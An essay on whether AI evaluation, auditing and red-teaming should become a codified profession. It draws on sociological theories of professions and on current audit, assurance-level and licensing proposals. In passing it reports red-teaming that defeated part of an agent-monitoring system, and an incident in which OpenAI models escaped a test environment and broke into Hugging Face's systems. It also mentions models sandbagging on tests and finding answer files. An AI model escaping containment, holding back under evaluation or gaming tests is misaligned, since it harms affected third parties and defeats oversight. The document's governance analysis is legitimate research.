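# When AI safety work turns from open research into codified professional practice

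## What AI evaluators, auditors and red teams do

AI evaluation, auditing and red-teaming are ways of finding out what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its developer has described it accurately. The work began as research, and researchers could change their methods whenever they found better ones. Some of it is now becoming compulsory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to using qualified outside evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. People who do this work disagree about how much of it is ready to be codified, meaning written down as a procedure, standard or rule that others should or must follow.

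### Four kinds of work

An evaluation tests, under stated conditions, what an AI model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models' scores. A more elaborate kind is the uplift study. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gives an example from biology. One group of participants gets a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems), another gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesizing a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much danger the model adds to what people could already do with a search engine.

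The meaning of a test result depends heavily on the stated test conditions. To find the upper limit of a dangerous capability, testers work on the model before its developer adds safeguards, and they may train it further or give it extra tools. Drawing out a model's full ability like this is called elicitation. To find out how well the safeguards hold, they test the model with safeguards in place, mostly by varying the prompts. A low score on this second kind of test may only mean that the safeguards worked, and the model could still have the dangerous capability.

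An auditor examines a system, or a developer's controls and claims, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. For example, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, then reviewed the company's methodology, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. METR was checking Anthropic's case for its models more than the models themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts this review among the first audits of a frontier developer, but places it at the lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance.

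Red-teaming is an adversarial search for flaws in a model or its safeguards, without a fixed list of what to look for. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A benchmark gives every model the same inputs, whereas a red-teamer can choose each attack based on how the system responded to the last one. Red-teaming produces a set of flaws, but no reliable estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly states that because red-teaming is adversarial, its findings should not be treated as representative of a population. The Frontier Model Forum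 considers red-teaming and evaluations complementary, because red teams can find a problem that an evaluation can then measure.

Assurance is the umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and it includes audits and red-teaming exercises. The term is most common in Britain. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that an AI system performs as intended, using a published international standard to measure bias. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes this service as an example of assurance based on technical standards.

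People in the field do not use "audit" and "evaluation" consistently. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, asked experts about the terms for a report on AI testing. He said on the podcast *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024) that some treated audits as a subset of evaluation, while others treated evaluation as a subset of audits. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) found similar disagreement among the 15 professionals and experts they interviewed. Several with experience in fields like financial services objected to casual use of "audit", which has a specific regulatory meaning for them. Others found the word useful with clients.

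The dispute over the word "audit" has some substance. In a financial audit, everyone knows from the start what the auditor will check, and Jones would reserve the word for AI work with that sort of structure. By his standard, METR's review of the sabotage report was at best an early attempt at an audit, because the field had no agreed procedure for such a review.

### First, second and third parties

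It also matters who does the assessing, because insiders know the system far better than outsiders but have more reason to judge it leniently. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own products or practices. In a second-party assessment, as Groves and colleagues define it, an outside assessor works under contract to the company. A third-party assessor has no contract with the company; a government might appoint one, for example.

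Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second and third party may not be clear, and most writers ignore it. Brundage and colleagues call outside evaluators of frontier AI "third-party", but report that these evaluators typically work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case with the developer. The UK government also uses the term for firms that sell assurance. Under the stricter definition, nearly all the work these evaluators and firms do is second-party.

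When a developer calls an assessment "third-party", the term means little more than that outsiders did the work. The developer may still have paid for the assessment or been able to withhold the findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. This makes it awkward for them to deliver bad news.

Outside investigators can lack the access they need even when a company invites them in. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues write that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic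 and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. This arrangement, known as embedded assessment, is meant to give evaluators inside knowledge while keeping them independent.

### Standards, certification, accreditation and licences

Four more terms come up whenever people discuss making this work official, and they are easy to mix up.

A standard is a document in which a recognized body sets out requirements or guidelines, normally after a consensus process. Certification is a formal statement that a person, organization or system meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a formal finding that a body is competent to test, audit or certify others.

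ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. A company that wants to demonstrate that it meets the standard goes to a certification body, which examines the company's arrangements and issues a certificate. Customers also need to know whether the certification body is competent, so in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses certification bodies against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. UKAS was still piloting the scheme for AI in September 2025, when a first group of certification bodies had completed it and 12 more had applications in progress.

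ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how companies manage AI, so a company can hold a genuine certificate from an accredited body without anyone having tested whether a particular one of its models is dangerous.

Individuals can also hold certificates, but these are checked less. In 2025 the UK government found that certifications relevant to AI assurance already existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organization with UKAS accreditation.

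Unlike a certificate, a licence is a legal requirement for doing the work at all. An unlicensed dentist who fills a tooth is breaking the law, for example, while people can sell AI audits without a certificate wherever no law covers the practice. In some occupations the law protects only a title, such as chartered surveyor, so others may do similar work but may not use the title. Lawmakers in some US states have begun to consider who may audit AI developers, and such restrictions would bring AI auditing closer to a licensed occupation like dentistry.

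### From a research community to an industry

None of this apparatus existed when the work started. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) traces AI safety to a community that began forming in the early 2000s around a few connected ideas. These included effective altruism, which asks how to do the most good with the resources one has, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Members worried most that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence.

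The researchers call this an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied four settings in which it produced knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Money came in quickly in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. The fund dissolved when the business went bankrupt, but the community continued, and its members spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations.

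None of those four sites is an exam, a register of practitioners or an agreed manual. The study opens with an imaginary but typical student who joins a reading group, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. That is a normal way into a research field, where colleagues can read and dispute each other's papers. But it gives a regulator or customer much less basis for deciding whether to rely on a stranger's test results.

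The study by Ahmed and colleagues covers only some of the origins of this work. It deliberately leaves out the "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on the harms that AI systems already do. Bias auditing of hiring software, which New York City requires under Local Law 144, probably owes more to that community than to people worried about extinction. Finance has also contributed people and methods. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues described working with data scientists from the financial sector, who checked AI systems with techniques that the sector uses on risk models.

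AI developers have internal teams for this work. A few specialized private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, test frontier models from outside. Governments also have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

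The commercial market for AI assurance is much larger. The UK government counted more than 524 companies selling it in Britain, employing an estimated 12,500 people, although only about 80 of them specialize in it. Most of this market has little to do with frontier models. A consultant who checks a recruitment tool for bias and a researcher who spends three weeks attacking an agent monitor might both call themselves AI auditors, and it would be hard to write one set of rules that suits both.

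### What would have to be true first

Companies and academics told Jones's team in 2024 that they would like regulators to tell them which evaluations to run. But regulators can only tell them what testers have already worked out. A government that wanted to require uplift studies would have to decide how many participants to recruit, how much biology they should know and which version of the model they should get. It would also want some evidence that two competent teams following the same instructions would get roughly the same result, and that the result was related to the real danger.

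Each method described above raises the same question of what must be true of the method and its users before anyone can write it down and require others to follow it.

There are three main positions on when to codify this work. Brundage and colleagues would do it now, with common standards and an accreditation scheme for auditors, arguing that AI is spreading faster than the institutions meant to check it. The UK government would certify people first, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework, and leave the certification of methods until practice has settled. The code and framework would come from a consortium in which BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads on professionalization (as techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*). The third position is to delay codifying, because a test that everyone must run is hard to get rid of if it turns out to measure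 the wrong thing.

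## How sociologists explain the making of a profession

People practised medicine, law and accounting long before anyone set exams in them. Sociologists try to explain how members of these occupations came to decide who may do the work and how to do it. Older theories focus on schools, associations and licences, while later ones focus on markets and competition between occupations for the same work. These theories differ on what to expect from codification. A written standard may spread good practice, but it may also shut out competitors or let an employer give the work to cheaper staff.

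### Wilensky's sequence

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations and described a typical order of events. First, people start doing the work full time. They then set up training, which eventually moves into universities. Next, they form an association, whose members argue about what the job is and who is competent to do it. The association campaigns for legal protection, usually a licence, and finally adopts a formal code of ethics.

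In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) wrote that the main theme of his earlier article was that few occupations would ever achieve the authority of the established professions. He considered independent expertise and an ideal of service stronger evidence of a profession than the spread of licences and certificates.

Occupations often take these steps in a different order. Wilensky knew this and attributed the exceptions to power struggles. But in parts of Europe the exceptions look more like a second pattern. Magali Sarfatti Larson's *Professions Today* (2018) describes how the German state, wanting better-trained officials and teachers, set strict exams that practitioners did not control. The state got involved near the start, whereas in Wilensky's sequence an association approaches it near the end.

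AI assurance is also taking Wilensky's steps out of order. The consortium planned in Britain would begin with a code of ethics, which is his last step, and Illinois has made audits compulsory before the field has agreed what training an auditor needs. The German case suggests that this need not prevent a profession from forming, since the state's exams eventually gave several professions some independence from powerful patrons. However, law was already an old university subject, so the examiners had established material to test. People who want to license AI auditors would have to settle much of the syllabus first.

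### Larson and the protected market

Larson argues in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) that professions result from a campaign, which she calls the professional project. Members of an occupation try to turn one scarce resource, specialized knowledge, into another, secure income and status.

Sociologists begin with the problem of selling trained work. Customers will not pay extra for a trained practitioner unless they can tell that person's service from others'. Practitioners therefore train all recruits in much the same way, so a certificate means roughly the same thing whoever holds it. Larson calls this the "production of producers". Long training is expensive, and few people will put up with it unless they expect a protected market afterwards. The market cannot provide that protection, so the occupation asks the state for closure, meaning restrictions on who may do or sell the work.

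On this account, practitioners have a commercial reason to codify their knowledge even if their methods are poor. Larson's best evidence comes from medicine. Mainstream and homeopathic doctors fought bitterly over patients in the nineteenth century, and she writes that the winners did not win by being demonstrably better. Medicine got its well-protected position once bacteriology had given it something effective to offer. Engineers arguably had a stronger scientific claim in the same period but never got comparable protection. Doctors sold to a huge number of unorganized individuals who all cared about their health, while engineers mostly worked for large, powerful employers and their technology kept changing.

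Outside evaluators of frontier models resemble the engineers much more closely. They have a handful of possible clients, and those clients control access to the models. If Larson is right, evaluators have little chance of closing the market through their own efforts, and evaluation would become a licensed occupation only if legislators wanted it to.

In 2018 Larson listed several faults in the book. It covered only England and the United States, and it ignored that the classic professions were mostly male and white. She also thought she had been wrong to treat a profession as a single actor from the start, because somebody first had to unite its members. This last correction is important for AI auditing, whose practitioners have such different backgrounds that it would be an exaggeration to say they share a project.

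### Freidson's defence of professional control

Eliot Freidson started from a similar description but was more sympathetic. *Theory and the Professions* (Freidson, 1989) defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. Crafts such as carpentry can also meet this definition, so Freidson distinguishes professions by their formal, theoretical knowledge, which members usually teach in universities.

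*Professionalism* (Freidson, 2001) compares three ways to organize work: consumers control it in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and workers control it themselves under professionalism, which has its own logic. The argument for control by workers is that some work needs discretionary judgement, and neither customers nor managers know enough to tell whether a practitioner has judged well.

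This fits AI evaluation quite well. The public cannot inspect a model, and managers at the developer may have a launch date to meet. But any occupation seeking an undeserved monopoly would also claim that outsiders cannot judge its work. Freidson wrote that professions rarely, if ever, perform as well as they claim to, yet lose their privileges slowly. Even after revolutions, professions regained their privileges in virtually every case. This is a reason for caution about giving a young occupation exclusive rights.

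Freidson also argues that university teachers of medicine or law have time to develop their profession's ideas and procedures because they do not have to earn their living from practice. A profession can therefore change its own methods, while crafts have to keep defending themselves against innovations from outside. So codifying practice need not end research, if somebody has the time and money to continue it and the authority to revise the rules.

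Professional control also depends on who the clients are. Freidson cites a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, in which lawyers at prestigious firms serving large corporations had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers serving individuals and small businesses. Few clients are as concentrated, expert and rich as frontier AI developers. A licence would give evaluators a protected title, but the developers could still make many of the decisions about evaluations.

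Brundage and colleagues try to address this kind of pressure in their design for an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. They want substantial representation on its board from outside the AI and auditing industries, and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members. This would make the body harder for developers to capture, and would also leave auditors with much less control over their own work than Freidson's ideal profession has.

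Larson thinks Freidson drew the contrast between professionalism and bureaucracy too sharply. Most professionals now work for organizations, and she finds it more useful to study the kinds of professionalism that develop inside them. AI evaluation supports her view, since many evaluators are employed by the companies whose models they test.

### Abbott and the competition for work

Andrew Abbott criticized earlier scholars for studying how professions were organized and neglecting the work professionals did. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (Abbott, 1986), he examined complaints about unqualified legal practice in England between 1870 and 1940 and in two American states between 1910 and 1950. American lawyers competed mainly with corporations and English lawyers with the state, and Abbott used this difference to explain why the two legal professions had developed differently.

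Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) turned this into a general theory. Professions compete for jurisdiction, a recognized claim to a kind of work, and one profession's gain is often another's loss. A new technology or law can create work that no profession has claimed yet, or weaken a profession's claim to work it already has.

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment, medical terms that he applies to every profession. In diagnosis, the practitioner picks out the relevant facts of a case and assigns it to a category the profession recognizes. Treatment is the action the practitioner takes or recommends. Inference is the reasoning that connects diagnosis to treatment when the connection is not obvious. A doctor needs little inference to treat a simple fracture, because the diagnosis more or less determines the treatment, but needs a lot when a patient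 has been vaguely ill for months.

The amount of inference a task requires affects how secure a profession's jurisdiction over it is. An employer can give a task that requires almost no inference to someone cheaper or to a machine. But practitioners have trouble showing outsiders why to believe them when their work seems to consist entirely of inference.

Abbott makes a similar argument about abstraction, the general knowledge that an occupation uses to define its problems and claim new ones. He thought abstraction distinguished professions from other occupations. According to a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians have, or develop an ethics code, as estate agents have. This directly challenges Wilensky, whose sequence ends with licensing and an ethics code. Abbott gives car repair as an example of an occupation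 that lacks abstraction. Mechanics know how to fix cars, but they lack a general theory of engines that would let them claim the repair of every machine with an engine.

An occupation with too little abstract knowledge therefore has trouble keeping its work when the tools change. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also called *The system of professions*, recounts his related example of cataloguing, an esoteric skill that became clerical work within the profession after librarians codified it. An AI evaluator whose only skill is running one company's benchmark would be in a similarly weak position.

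Too much abstraction can also weaken a profession's claim to exclusive expertise. If evaluators said that their expertise was "judging risk", lawyers, accountants and insurers could all say they already do that. Wilensky had reached much the same view, and considered it the most original idea in his article. He wrote that the best basis for exclusive jurisdiction is knowledge that is neither so general that lay people already have it nor so specific that it is "easily programmed". The second condition is harder to meet now that AI agents can do a large share of routine software work.

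#### Where professions make their claims

Occupations claim jurisdiction in the workplace, before the public and in law, and the results often differ across the three. Abbott's 1986 article cites one estimate that England had about five managing clerks for every solicitor in 1939, and a much lower estimate for the 1960s. The law distinguished carefully between solicitors and clerks, but in a busy office their tasks were bound to overlap.

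Formal agreements can also have little effect. The American Bar Association reached national agreements with other occupations over who could do what, including with collection agencies in 1937 and accountants in 1944. Abbott judged that these dealings had little to do with "workplace reality". State-level agreements also had little effect, because practitioners in the other occupations ignored them.

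A statute about AI auditors should therefore be only part of the evidence about who audits AI, along with who writes the tests, who runs them and whose objection can delay a release.

#### How the contests end

Abbott calls the outcome of a contest a settlement. The strongest is full control, where one profession has the work to itself. Under subordination, another occupation does some of the work but takes direction, as nurses traditionally did from doctors. Two professions can also divide the labour between them as equals, as an architect and a structural engineer do on the same building.

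Under advisory control, which is weaker, one profession may interpret or comment on another's decisions but cannot make them, as when an ethicist advises a surgeon. Finally, professions may do similar work for different clients. A psychiatrist and a social worker might both offer talking therapy, with the psychiatrist seeing richer patients.

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report looks like advisory control. METR could criticize the company's reasoning, but Anthropic still decided what to do with its models. If the law required an auditor's approval before release, the auditor would have much closer to full control over one part of the decision.

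Abbott's theory is better at identifying contests than at predicting who will win them. According to the 2019 review, it has a great many variables and no formula for weighing them. Larson's disagreement is more basic. She thinks knowledge of any kind was never enough to defeat a rival, and she would give the central role to the state and the university. The doctors' victory over the homeopaths supports her, while the decline of cataloguing supports Abbott. In AI auditing, Abbott would look at whether evaluators can explain new kinds of failure better than their rivals can, while Larson would look at which occupation the legislature trusts and who trains the recruits.

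### What practitioners cannot write down

All these theories assume that professionals know something that is hard to put in a manual. Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille gave this idea its best-known form in a 1970 study of the French university hospital system. They described each kind of work by its ratio of indetermination to technicality. Technicality is the part of the work that people can master and pass on as rules, while indetermination is the part that can't be reduced to rules and that people attribute to the practitioner's talent or experience. The ratio is a way to compare occupations, not a number anyone can measure, and Jamous and Peloille thought it was high in professions.

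The ratio can change, and people fight over it. Leading hospital doctors had good reason to stress clinical flair, because it protected their position against researchers with laboratory methods. When an experienced evaluator says that a task needs judgement that no procedure can replace, the evaluator may be right, or may be defending a job. The theory can't show which is true, so one has to test whether people who have the procedure but lack the experience get the same results.

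In the early 1970s, scientists at several British laboratories were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had already got working. Harry Collins interviewed them and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had succeeded using only written sources or advice from a middleman who had never built one. Everyone who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built a working laser, though even that contact did not guarantee success.

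Collins later explained that one obstacle was an electrical lead that had to be short. At first the people with working lasers did not realize that its length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. A visitor who copied the whole layout would get the length right without knowing why.

This is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that practitioners use but cannot fully write down. Some of it is tacit only temporarily, as with the lead, whose correct length physicists could put in the instructions once they understood the problem. In later work Collins distinguished this sort of knowledge from skills that people pick up only by living among others who have them, such as knowing what is appropriate to say in a conversation. Time and more research should help with knowledge of the first sort, but may never produce a manual for conversational skills.

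Elicitation probably involves both. An evaluator's choice of time limit or tool set-up could be like the short lead, strongly affecting the score although nobody has thought to record it. Noticing that a model's failure looks odd, and following it up, may be more like conversation. Professional bodies can operate before they have written everything down. Boyce's *The Professions as Knowledge Exchange Systems* argues that they codify esoteric knowledge that is partly tacit, and make up for the difficulty of exchanging it by seeking legitimacy and announcing ethical principles. Clients who cannot check the knowledge then rely on the profession's reputation.

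In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), Gil Eyal distinguishes experts, who have a recognized claim to a task, from expertise, which is whatever it takes to get the task done and can include instruments, institutions and people with no credentials. His case is the rise in autism diagnoses. According to a summary on the sociology website The Society Pages, he argues that a new kind of autism expertise came from changed relationships among parents, therapists, researchers and activists, without the experts gaining new knowledge or skills. For example, doctors began to take parents' observations more seriously, and parents took an active part in treatment.

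The distinction is useful because experts can be present when expertise is missing. The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the escape at OpenAI were experts by any reasonable standard, but they could not query the model involved. A scheme that certifies only individuals would not have given them that access.

### One test result in three steps

To see how Abbott's steps apply to an evaluation, suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network. The model succeeds in three of 20 attempts.

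To make the diagnosis, the evaluator reads the logs and decides which successes count, since one that depended on a mistake in the test set-up might not. The evaluator also has to separate refusals from real failures. If all three successes are genuine and the model never refused, the success rate is 15%, but with so few attempts a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The evaluator then assigns the result to a category, such as "can sometimes complete the attack unaided".

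Inference begins with the question of what 15% implies. A real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 10, this is about 80%. At the ends of the confidence interval, it would be about 28% and 99%.

The arithmetic is easy, but the evaluator has to decide whether it applies. The attempts may not be independent, since the model could be failing for the same reason each time. The 80% figure could be too high, because a real company might notice the first few break-ins and block the rest. It could also be too low, because the evaluator may have elicited the model's abilities poorly or the model may have recognized the test and held back. Two competent evaluators could therefore agree on what the logs show and still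 disagree about how dangerous the model is.

The treatment is a recommendation, such as delaying the release, adding safeguards or giving access only to vetted customers. It should depend partly on whether the developer can reverse the release, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not one that people have already downloaded.

Diagnosis is the easiest of these steps to write down, especially the counting. A standard can fix the number of attempts, the definition of success, the handling of refusals and the formula for the interval. Treatment is harder to write down than it looks. A company can adopt a rule such as "no release without extra safeguards above 10%", but whoever chose 10% had to make the inference in advance, without having seen this model or this network. An evaluator who follows the rule doesn't have to make a judgement on the day, but also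 can't correct the threshold if it was badly chosen.

A standard made up of a counting procedure and a threshold would leave the evaluator very little to infer. Abbott's theory predicts that the developer would then give the test to junior staff or to software, as libraries gave cataloguing to clerks. That might be a good outcome if the threshold is sound, but the people who run the test will be poorly placed to notice if it is not.

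### Signs that research has become codified practice

Codification usually starts well before anyone publishes a standard. In *The institutionalization of expertise in university licensing*, Owen-Smith (2011) observed an office that licenses a university's inventions. Staff worked together on awkward, pressing problems, and some of their improvised solutions became general rules and professional knowledge. The same could happen in an AI evaluation team. Someone might discover that a model has found the file containing a test's answers, and a year later every test plan might include a check for such files, even though half the team has never heard of the incident.

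Another sign is a change in who has to explain their choice of method. A researcher is expected to justify using a method, but once it has become standard practice, only someone who departs from it needs a reason.

Codification also changes training. People learned to build the TEA laser from those who had built one, and many newcomers to AI safety have learned from its researchers in a similar way. Under codified practice, a stranger can take a course, pass an exam and be trusted with the work. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme of this kind. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in particular specialties.

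Names also tend to settle as a profession forms, and in this respect AI safety still looks like research. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers' roles in technology, notes that "algorithmic fairness" was once the popular label, that "responsible AI" came next and that "AI safety" followed. It treats these changes of name as one sign that the people involved have yet to form settled disciplines. The disagreement over whether an audit is a type of evaluation, or the reverse, suggests the same. According to the 2019 review, Abbott would warn that an occupation that cannot agree on its name and basic vocabulary is open to attack by others.

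The most visible signs are in laws and contracts, which begin to refer to the method. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety researchers and auditors, provided that the auditors follow "established best practices". If legislators adopt that condition, a tester who tries something new could lose the protection. A method that began as one team's choice would then have legal force even if no statute described it.

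Official documents can mislead, though, as the Bar Association's agreements did. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) is largely about checks that reassure people without telling them much. Daily work is better evidence, such as what happens when an evaluator thinks of a better test halfway through a job. A researcher can switch to it and explain the change in the write-up, while an auditor working to a fixed standard has to finish the old test or ask permission to stop.

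## The case for codifying now

Most people who want to codify now accept that a fixed standard can leave auditors running a test that is no longer very informative, but they think waiting is worse. Customers, investors and governments already rely on assessments of AI systems, and without common rules they cannot easily tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

### What an audit would cover

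Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal. In their definition, a frontier AI auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Very little work met this definition in December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Assessments were usually one-off, and developers often changed their systems afterwards without letting outsiders reassess the risks. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on this kind of evaluation.

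Brundage and colleagues also think evaluators focus too much on individual models. An evaluator might correctly find that a company's main product has good safeguards, but miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. The company might relax a filter the week after the test. Or it might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. The researchers call these abstraction errors, because the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part of it. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

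### Four levels of assurance

An auditor cannot check everything in three weeks, so the proposal includes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that shows how much the auditor accepted without checking. The cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
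| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and staff followed the release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
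| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even assuming it tried to cheat | Completely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor interviews staff, reads internal safety documents and checks that the model under test is the one customers get. At AAL-3 the auditor can inspect the inner workings of every model and examine any decision, and someone other than the company has to pay. At AAL-4 the auditor would make unannounced inspections and test hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses like verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

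The January 2026 AAL proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It also defines AAL-3 and AAL-4, although nobody could carry them out at the time. It estimates that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment begins soon.

Levels such as "AAL-1" classify an audit's conclusions and leave the choice of tests fairly open, so the scale could remain in use even if auditing methods changed several times. A customer who reads "AAL-1" knows not to infer that the company has no hidden models, whichever tests the auditor ran. The scale would be much less useful if two auditors with the same evidence tended to reach different conclusions, and Brundage and colleagues ask funders to pay for research on how often that happens.

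### Accrediting and inspecting auditors

The specialist endorsements in the proposed accreditation scheme might cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, alignment or capability evaluation. Organizations could also earn accreditation, based on their qualified staff and quality controls. People without a credential could still do technical analysis in a limited role. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to recruit academics, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the income.

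The oversight body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would write auditing standards, subject to final government approval. It would also inspect the auditors' work, possibly by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine bad auditors or take away their accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues recognize that companies may optimize for whatever a standard measures, and that standards can take years to update while AI changes in months. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed while letting the practices change. Auditors would follow a common process for scoping, gathering evidence and reporting, but would choose their own metrics and methods. This codifies less than critics might fear, but it makes the inspectors' job harder, because they would need to be about as expert as the auditors to judge whether an unfamiliar method was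 good enough.

### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has developed a different way to set goals while leaving methods open. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. The government authorizes these regulators and supervises the market. Several regulators compete in each field, but *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) specifies that they do not compete on how far they achieve public goals.

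For example, a government might require that a model not significantly help novices make a pathogen. One regulator might demand an uplift study, while another might monitor how customers use the model. If both approaches met the government's target, the developer could buy the cheaper one, so regulators would have a reason to invent better methods.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, describes the model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* as outcome-based government standards combined with a competitive market of licensed experts. Its Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its word. Legislators have taken up the model in several places, including California with SB 813. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state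 department approve up to five such organizations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

Somebody has to measure the outcomes, and that is difficult. Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how hitting a test barrier relates to hitting another car. If the goal is to prevent a rare catastrophe, the government learns very little from years without one about which private regulators are any good. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom itself concedes that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure AI systems properly.

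### Licensing the people who build AI

In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that the law should require anyone who builds commercial AI to hold a licence. A licensing body of AI engineers would set entry requirements, write technical and ethical rules, and suspend or expel people who broke them.

One argument for licensing engineers is that an auditor usually sees a system after engineers have made the important decisions, and users can often get around safeguards that a company adds at the end. A licence would also help engineers refuse bad orders. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently, and Sharma thinks an AI engineer should be able to resist an unsafe deadline in the same way.

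In a later article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Sharma gives the example of AI tools that companies and researchers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review of 731 systems for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found only five that performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Reviewers of such tools found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them. Avoiding those errors required no new science, so they are good evidence for at least some codification.

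Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, since the field is new and its members disagree about standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalize, because having to write enforceable rules would make the field mature. Courts would judge engineers by what other experts consider acceptable. An engineer could hold a minority view without committing malpractice if responsible experts supported it.

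Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source work, arguing that a doctor studying a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. That would protect research from premature rules. But frontier companies do research and build products in the same place, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had escaped from a test environment. The licensing board would also have to decide whether "AI engineering" includes testing models. If the term excludes testing, the scheme would license the people who build models but change little for evaluators.

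### Why not wait for better methods?

These proposals would codify different things, but their supporters give similar reasons for starting soon. The first is that a market for AI assurance already exists and works badly. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies call one of a few well-known firms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said she has to help clients define a good result "a hundred percent of the time". Each client may get a thoughtful evaluation, but nobody can compare it with another firm's.

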